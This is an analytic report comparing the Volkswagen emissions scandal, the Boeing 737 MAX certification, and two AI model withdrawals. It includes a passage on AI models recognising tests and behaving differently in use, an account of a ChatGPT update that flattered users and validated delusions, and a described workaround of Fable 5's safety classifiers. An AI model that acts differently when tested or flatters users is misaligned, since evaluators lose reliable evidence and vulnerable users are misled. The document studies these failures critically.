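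In 2014, California's Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen to explain the results. For more than 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen employees supplied data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. Volkswagen also said a voluntary recall would solve the problem. The regulators tested the cars themselves and asked increasingly specific questions. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for a part or program that disables emission controls in normal driving.

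The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. It covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A second notice, in November, covered cars with 3.0-litre engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen had reportedly installed the software in 11 million cars worldwide.

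Repairing the cars took much longer. California rejected Volkswagen's recall plan for the 2.0-litre cars in January 2016. That June the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the case over those cars, and in December it agreed to recall 83,000 of the 3.0-litre cars, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. The timeline in EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* shows that regulators did not approve the first repair for the 2.0-litre cars until January 2017, nearly 16 months after the first notice.

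Slides from West Virginia University (2019) credit the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) with initiating the work, the university with investigating, and California with having "carried the torch". The university found the discrepancy for less than $70,000 but couldn't make Volkswagen account for it. The regulators could, because nobody may sell a car in the United States without their certificate.

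### What regulators tested and what they took on trust

Routine testing by carmakers and regulators missed Volkswagen's cheating. Makers tested their cars before sale, and American regulators ran confirmatory tests on about 15% of vehicles, according to ICCT (2015). After sale, makers tested cars that customers had driven, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither after-sale programme revealed a problem with Volkswagen. Europe relied more on government testing before sale, and its regulators missed the cheating too.

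These checks failed because they used laboratory procedures that the software could recognise. No American rule required road tests of cars like these, though regulators did require them for heavy trucks. In 1998, the EPA had accused makers of heavy-truck engines of using defeat devices.

Some invented figures show how little a pass was worth. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a car cheats at 10%. Honest cars pass the laboratory test 95% of the time, and cheating cars always pass. After a pass, the chance that the car cheats is

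0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 10.5%.

The pass slightly raises the estimated chance that the car is cheating, and repeating the test wouldn't help. Suppose the regulator instead measures the car on the road, where honest cars pass 80% of the time and cheating cars pass 10%. A pass there lowers the chance of cheating to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.72), or 1.4%.

Regulators measured the exhaust themselves, at least for some cars, but largely relied on the maker's own account of the software. To get a certificate, a maker had to describe and justify every device that could change how the emission controls worked. Volkswagen's applications to the EPA also included a signed statement about those controls, according to the facts it agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice. Volkswagen should have included the cheating software in those descriptions, but concealed it. Regulators asked the same of every carmaker,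 so they were trusting a procedure more than Volkswagen itself.

A week after the first notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. Volkswagen's later settlement required the company to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that outside testers had used to catch it.

Likewise, if an AI model can recognise a test, passing it is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, and some models do show signs of recognising tests. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote their software to detect tests, but a model might learn to tell tests from ordinary use without its developer intending it. An honest developer could therefore publish a good test result without realising that it is misleading. Like the West Virginia team, evaluators can test a model in conditions as close as possible to ordinary use and compare its behaviour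 there with its behaviour in the official test.

### Did Volkswagen's good name delay suspicion?

The evidence that public trust in Volkswagen took the place of testing is weak. Volkswagen advertised the cars as "clean diesel", and *Green Car Journal* named the 2009 Jetta TDI its Green Car of the Year, according to a photo caption in Automotive News' *VW Accused of Using 'Defeat Device' Software in 482,000 Diesels* (2015). The car was admired for being clean when it wasn't, but the award doesn't show that any official skipped a test because of it.

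The design of the tests can explain the delay without Volkswagen's reputation playing a part, because the laboratory procedure would have missed this software in any company's cars. The EPA also had reasons to be wary of carmakers, including Volkswagen. It had accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in 1973, and Yacobucci lists later cases involving General Motors, Honda, Ford and others.

A fall in trust didn't lead to the discovery either. The ICCT chose the cars by their technology, and two of the three happened to be Volkswagens. The university wrote in its slides that "serendipity played a major role".

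By keeping its record clean, Volkswagen's cheating may have made the EPA slightly less likely to pick its cars for after-sale tests. The EPA chose cars partly from makers' test results and certification data, partly from customers' complaints, and partly at random. The software kept the test results clean, and owners were unlikely to complain about a gas they couldn't detect. Volkswagen's clean record was no evidence of honesty, and the same is true of the clean record of an AI developer whose first model nobody examined.

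If trust in Volkswagen delayed its exposure, it probably did so in the 18 months after the study, when more suspicious regulators might have rejected the company's excuses sooner. But the regulators kept testing and asking questions, which people don't usually do when they are satisfied by a company's reputation. EPA records showing that the agency tested respected makers less often than others with similar results would be better evidence that trust reduced scrutiny.

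Customers probably relied on the "clean diesel" label, but they had no practical alternative. The study cost about $23,000 for each car it tested, far too much to spend on checking one purchase, and the pollution mostly harmed other people. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that trust in a maker reduces checking. Checking continued as Volkswagen's reputation grew, but the method used couldn't detect the fault.

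### What the scandal cost other German makers

Once the cheating became public, it damaged the reputations of companies that had nothing to do with it. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) measured how it affected the American sales of German carmakers outside the Volkswagen group.

The study combines two methods. The first, difference-in-differences, compares the change in sales at the carmakers being studied with the change at carmakers the scandal should not have affected. It assumes that, without the scandal, sales at both groups would have followed the same trend. The second is a statistical model of demand, which uses people's purchases to estimate how much they value different cars.

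The scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut these makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

In an earlier version, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart had a net loss of about 105,000 car sales, worth $5.2 billion. Sales fell mainly because the makers' reputations suffered, and also because buyers turned away from diesel, but customers leaving Volkswagen offset part of the loss. The 34.6% covers only the spillover, so it can't be compared directly with this net figure.

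The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. The cars in the earlier estimate were worth about $50,000 each ($5.2 billion ÷ 105,000), so a loss of $2,057 is only about 4% of the price. For a loss that small to cut the makers' sales by a third, buyers would have to be very willing to switch makes.

Volkswagen had shown that a carmaker could fool the official tests, so a pass meant less than before for any car, whether German, Japanese or American. An additional fall for German makers suggests that buyers treated nationality as a sign of honesty, even though the BMW in the West Virginia study had mostly stayed within the limit. Parents in 2007 seem to have judged toy makers as a group in much the same way.

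A company in this position has good reason to want outsiders to test its rivals. BMW or Mercedes-Benz could have paid for a study like West Virginia's years earlier, at a tiny fraction of what the scandal cost them. But exposing Volkswagen sooner would probably have hurt their own sales, and testers might have found high emissions from their own diesels, as the West Virginia team did when they drove the BMW up a mountain.

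## How the US regulator came to rely on Boeing for the 737 MAX

Volkswagen fooled regulators who tested cars themselves, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had handed much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Passengers had no say in approving the aircraft, so this case concerns officials' trust in Boeing rather than the public's.

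### How Boeing approves parts of its own designs

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, the FAA has to certify that its design meets the safety rules. American law lets the agency delegate parts of this work to qualified private individuals. At Boeing, these delegates are selected employees who examine and approve tests and analyses. They work for Boeing but are supposed to represent the FAA in this role.

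The FAA delegates because it lacks the staff and expertise to do everything itself, and hiring enough engineers would be expensive. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers. Those engineers had to review the work the FAA had kept and audit Boeing's delegates.

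At first, the FAA let Boeing accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how a company will show that its design meets the rules. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification, including plans covering the software later implicated in both crashes, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

The FAA treated the MAX as an update of the 737, which dates from 1967, rather than as a wholly new aircraft. The rules for updated models require a new assessment only of the changed parts and the parts those changes affect.

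### How MCAS grew

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two sensors on the fuselage measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. If the measured angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

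Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX handled unacceptably at low speed when close to stalling. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds, with more power to move the stabiliser.

Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer for the 737 MAX, later told congressional investigators that he hadn't known MCAS depended on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers.

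### What Boeing told the FAA

The most detailed account of what Boeing disclosed is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of it rests on Boeing's own emails and test records, which show the following:

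- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. At least four delegates knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules didn't require Boeing to share it.
- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Minutes of the meeting warned that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan.
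- In March 2016, within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. Investigators couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
- In June 2016, a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight. Colleagues discounted them, and the delegate didn't tell the FAA.

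Boeing had a strong financial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests did know about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents on the changes. Those documents should have given the engineers the information that the flight-test staff already had.

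### How the safety assessment went wrong

The safety assessment treated one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no higher than one in 10 million per flight hour. To show that MCAS met this limit, the assessment multiplied two probabilities:

chance that the system fails × chance that the aircraft is in certain flight conditions ≤ 1 in 10,000,000.

It put the second probability at 1 in 1,000. The system could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still pass, a thousand times more often than the limit would otherwise have allowed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this isn't standard practice. In its view, the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which conditions to test in flight. Multiplying the two probabilities makes sense only if a failure is harmless in all other conditions, but both crashes happened within minutes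 of take-off.

The assessment also depended on pilots correcting a false activation quickly. The FAA had assumed a reaction time of three seconds in its guidance since at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In one test, Boeing measured how the MAX handled after the stabiliser had moved at 0.2 degrees a second for three seconds, a total of 0.6 degrees. But MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, and in the 10 seconds that Boeing's own test pilot had needed to respond, it could move it more than four times as far. Airline pilots would also face a system that their manual didn't mention.

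After the redesign, Boeing didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. It also didn't add MCAS's operation at low speeds to the preliminary safety assessment it gave the FAA. The agency received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

The FAA originally kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

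### Two crashes and a chain of approvals

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The same fault had appeared on the previous day's flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log.

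The FAA ordered airlines to add emergency procedures to the flight manual but let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

China grounded the MAX first, followed by the European Union and then Canada. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the second crash.

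Until then, foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's approval. They do some reviewing of their own, but they don't fully recertify American aircraft. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, and a Malaysian airline was carrying passengers on it two months later.

Regulators are less likely to catch a fault when they rely on one another's reviews. As a hypothetical example, suppose a full review by any one regulator has a 30% chance of catching a fault like the one in MCAS. If four regulators review the design independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If only one reviews it and the other three accept its findings, the chance is 30%, even though the aircraft has four approvals.

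Foreign regulators relied on the FAA, the FAA relied on Boeing's delegates, and Boeing's chief project engineer relied on engineers who didn't report to him. An airline that saw all those approvals could easily have overestimated how many people had examined what MCAS would do if its sensor failed. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established position as the world's leading regulator.

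### The case for delegation

Flying had long been very safe with delegation in place. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and one airline passenger death in the United States in more than 10 years. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel thought even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

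In 2021 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General confirmed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Two senior House Republicans, quoted by AJOT, had already made the same point in the FAA's defence, though they accepted that the agency and Boeing had to re-examine their assumptions. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee instead concluded that if an aircraft this dangerous complied with the rules, the rules were flawed.

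The safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks, because good pilots and careful maintenance also prevent crashes. Fatal crashes are also so rare that checking could deteriorate for years before the record got noticeably worse.

A better argument for delegation is that a regulator without the manufacturer's expertise may check badly, though spotting the most serious weakness in MCAS didn't take rare expertise. Some of the FAA's engineers had limited experience of key parts of the MAX, and they might have approved the MCAS documents even if the FAA hadn't delegated the review to Boeing. The most serious weakness was that the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, which a Boeing delegate asked about in 2015. An FAA engineer with a clear description of the system could have asked the same question, but the description was scattered across several documents.

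### Trust, pressure and withheld information

Trust, lack of information and pressure all reduce how much officials check, and all played a part in the MAX's approval. An official who trusts a manufacturer could look more closely but decides not to. One who lacks information may not know there is anything to look at, and one under pressure may want to look but be unable to.

Pressure affected both Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reports that some engineers approved designs they had worked on. FAA managers also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example over protection against lightning on the 787. In a draft 2020 survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% thought it delegated too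 much to industry, so many of the people responsible for checking Boeing evidently didn't share their agency's confidence in it.

Trust best explains why the FAA delegated the MCAS safety documents to Boeing. A shortage of engineers is a reason to delegate some work, but the FAA probably wouldn't have delegated these documents unless it expected Boeing to handle them properly. Trust wasn't the only factor, because the agency might have kept the documents if it had understood the redesign. Like the buyer who skips a $20,000 test, the FAA acted on its estimate of the chance of a serious fault, and Boeing's silence about the redesign kept that estimate low.

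The case most clearly supports claim 3, that trusted makers are checked less, because the FAA relied on Boeing and then examined MCAS less closely. It only partly supports claim 2, since staff shortages and pressure also reduced the FAA's demand for its own checks. Boeing reused safety analyses from the previous 737 without enough scrutiny, which hints at claim 1, but this reflected confidence in an older aircraft more than in a company. Nothing suggests that the public's opinion of Boeing made a difference.

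These problems also have different remedies. Protecting delegates from retaliation reduces the pressure on them, and a duty to disclose makes it harder for the company to withhold information. But disclosure does little good if officials trust the company too much to read its reports critically, and the same is true under AI laws that rely on developers' self-reports.

### What Boeing has lost and regained

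In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegates. Earlier penalties had been small. Boeing settled two cases that included such allegations for $1.21 million, less than 1% of what simulator training could have cost it under the Southwest contract.

The law also required an expert panel to review how manufacturers use their delegated powers. The panel held more than 250 interviews, and its report, published by the FAA, describes Boeing delegates who doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. In 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

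In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In response, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. That October, the inspector general judged the agency's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. The FAA had no criteria for deciding when to return powers it had taken from Boeing, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). Boeing staff were also still under schedule pressure. In a May 2024 survey reported by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47% of them answered favourably when asked whether their teams kept up standards despite that pressure.

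The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Each new aircraft needs its own certificate before delivery, even when the FAA has already approved the design. Boeing kept its broader authorisation to act for the FAA, which the agency renewed for three years from June 2025.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA reported that both were finding similar production quality. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing issue all of them again (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). By then the FAA had also raised the production limit to 47 a month.

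This trust has a better basis than the trust that preceded the crashes, because the FAA compared Boeing's work with its own. But Boeing knew which weeks it was responsible for and that the FAA was comparing results, so its inspectors may have been more careful than they will be in future. The FAA plans to keep inspecting the factories and to use the time it saves to look for defects earlier in production.

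The FAA has become more involved in approving designs. When it certified a smaller version of the MAX in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments (FAA, 2026). It had delegated this kind of work for MCAS. But the DOT Office of Inspector General still lists its 2021 recommendation to update the rule for changed aircraft as unfinished. Under that rule, Boeing had based its case for the MAX partly on documents written for the previous 737.

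## Two AI models withdrawn after release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user within hours. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter people. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a government order. Both companies had tested their models before release, and both times people outside the company raised the concerns.

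### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it praised and agreed with people to please them. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

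OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, which had each looked harmless alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through several checks:

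- automated tests of maths, coding, conversation and personality
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model
- safety tests, mostly of whether a malicious user could do direct harm with it
- a trial with a small number of users, whose ratings and habits OpenAI compared with those of other users

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. The automated test results looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went with the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

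The trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery would, if anything, have improved the result. The fault and the good score also had the same cause in Volkswagen's laboratory tests, but unlike at Volkswagen, nobody at OpenAI had set out to cheat.

Users noticed the problem within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

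The public caught what the company had missed partly because so many more people were using the model. To illustrate, suppose one user in 10,000 recognises the flattery and complains about it in public. A trial with 5,000 users would have a 39% chance of producing at least one complaint, while 500 million users would produce about 50,000. Having more users helps only with faults that people can see in their own conversations.

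ChatGPT's users could hardly have asked for a check on the update, because OpenAI hadn't announced it. They kept trusting ChatGPT without knowing that its behaviour had changed. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't focused on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and those people were most at risk from a model that agreed with them. But OpenAI's mistake was to trust its own measurements more than its testers, and nothing suggests that it tested less because the public trusted it.

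OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the numbers look good. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one (Willison, 2025). Public criticism may therefore have improved the company's self-report, but outsiders still can't confirm how strongly the testers objected. OpenAI says it uses outside testers for its most advanced models and for risky new products, but it doesn't mention any for this update.

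### Fable 5's three days in public

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

Anthropic had built a reputation for caution. In April it had held back Mythos Preview, a model similar to Fable 5, because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking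 Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

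The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 pm.

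Anthropic replied that night that the flaw was narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding, and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing anything new.

### Who refused what

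The government says Anthropic wouldn't cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes another official calling the order "a last resort after begging them for hours".

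People close to Anthropic give a different account. They told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and wouldn't describe the threat. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Both versions could be mostly true. They agree that officials wanted the model taken down and that Anthropic hadn't done so before the order came. They disagree about whether Anthropic turned down a chance to repair it. Nobody can repair a safeguard in 90 minutes without knowing what is wrong with it, though a company can switch off a model in that time. Amodei argued on the phone that the flaw was narrow, and an official who wanted the model taken down may well have taken that as a refusal.

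Accounts of the days before the release also conflict. Axios's source said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. But Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, writes that officials had tried to get the company to delay the launch and it declined. Most of these details come from unnamed people defending their own side.

### What each side relied on

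A test could settle the most important disagreement, which was over what the workaround exposed. Fox Business reported that it opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, but Anthropic said it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

Anthropic later published some evidence for its position in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a weakness, and Anthropic said that all eight other models it tested could produce the same thing, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model. Katie Moussouris, who runs a computer security company, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report. However, Anthropic had chosen the tests and had given Moussouris the report. The results are good evidence that what Amazon obtained wasn't dangerous, but weaker evidence that nobody could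 have used the same technique to get something worse.

The officials relied on Amazon, at least at first. This was reasonable because an investor in Anthropic had little to gain from a false alarm. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to.

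If CAISI analysed Amazon's finding before the order, it had about a day to do it. The department didn't publish the analysis with the order. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked to see it, and also asked who had prepared it and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). As legal grounds, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain what their spies could do with the models.

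Anthropic's good reputation did little to protect it and may have made things worse. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), Sacks said the company's reaction was "very much at odds with their branding and ethos". Officials told Fox Business that its behaviour had created a lack of trust, and a government source complained to Axios that it was "overly confident". American carmakers with good reputations seem to have had the same problem, since buyers punished them more for a recall than they punished less reputable carmakers.

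Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the order by warning so often that its models were dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." If so, officials believed Anthropic's warnings but doubted its claims about safeguards. There is some logic to this, since a company has an obvious motive to overstate how safe its product is and less of one to overstate the danger, although making a model sound frightening also makes it sound impressive.

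Customers had even less information than officials. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the best results in Anthropic's published report on the models, partly because those results depended on the company's internal testing tools. Simula noted that other developers also report results this way.

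### Evidence, commitments or politics?

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before Fable 5, so officials were evidently judging who would use a model as well as how well its safeguards worked. On 30 June they lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

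As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. CAISI is an independent evaluator, but the public learned of its favourable verdict from the company whose safeguards it had tested. The verdict also raises the question of why the Commerce Department ordered the restrictions if the original safeguards were already that strong.

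One possible answer is that even strong safeguards can have a flaw worth fixing. Another is that officials wanted something besides a fix. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to report malicious use. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

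Anthropic was also in a political dispute with the government. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle its differences with the government whether or not it thought the order was justified. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the government's actions. Officials did treat OpenAI more gently, making the request before the model's full public launch and not imposing export controls.

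Commitments probably settled the dispute, after a technical repair had made a settlement possible. Evidence about the flaw was apparently not enough for officials, because they also needed promises about future models, which have no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe on 30 June. The two weeks of technical work on a classifier suggest that the dispute wasn't purely political either. Lutnick mentioned a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong people, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But he didn't explain what had changed, so outsiders must take the word of either the department or the company.

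After officials lost trust in Anthropic, the company promised them earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with the tests and computing power to run them. This is what one would expect if trust had been reducing the demand for checks. However, a presidential order of 2 June had already invited developers to share new models with the government before release, and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Some of the extra testing would probably have happened without the quarrel.

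### Whom Americans trusted to judge the model

Verasight ran its June 2026 poll a week after the order, while both models were still restricted. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to answer.

The three figures add up to 100%, and the full results in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) show that they are shares of all 1,690 adults surveyed. One of Verasight's pages introduces the 30% and 14% with the words "among the rest", which wrongly suggests that they exclude people without an opinion. Among those who chose a side, about 68% chose the government (30 ÷ 44).

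Republicans preferred the government by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight. Their party held the White House, so some may have been expressing loyalty more than a view about testing. But Democrats also preferred the government, despite the administration's prominent role in the dispute.

Few people can have been judging Anthropic on its record. Only 51% had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT, so much of the country didn't know about the reputation for caution that mattered a great deal in Washington. The question also didn't offer an independent expert as an option, which most people seem to favour in other polls. Verasight asked the question only after the order, so the answers can't show whether the order changed anyone's trust in Anthropic.

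### How the withdrawals compare with physical recalls

| Case | Who acted | How quickly | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | OpenAI | Three days after full release | Users' complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department, then Anthropic | About a day after Amazon's warning | Amazon's report and an unpublished government evaluation |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA | Three days after the second crash, more than four months after the first | Two crashes |
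| Volkswagen diesels | The EPA and California | More than a year after the road study | Road tests, laboratory tests and Volkswagen's admission |

The biggest difference from recalls of physical products is speed. Volkswagen owners kept driving their cars for more than a year after the first official notice because regulators hadn't yet approved a repair. A recalled toy can stay in a cupboard for years. OpenAI and Anthropic each changed a model in one place, which affected every user, and both had an older model available as a replacement. This wouldn't work for a model that people can download and run themselves, since the developer can't take back the copies.

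Companies can withdraw their own products, as OpenAI did and as Johnson & Johnson did with Tylenol. It is less clear who else can order a withdrawal. Aviation and environmental regulators have powers designed for unsafe aircraft and polluting cars. The Commerce Department used export law, which is meant to control what leaves the country and fits this case poorly. Harvard Law Review questions whether someone who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. The order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but they lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users.

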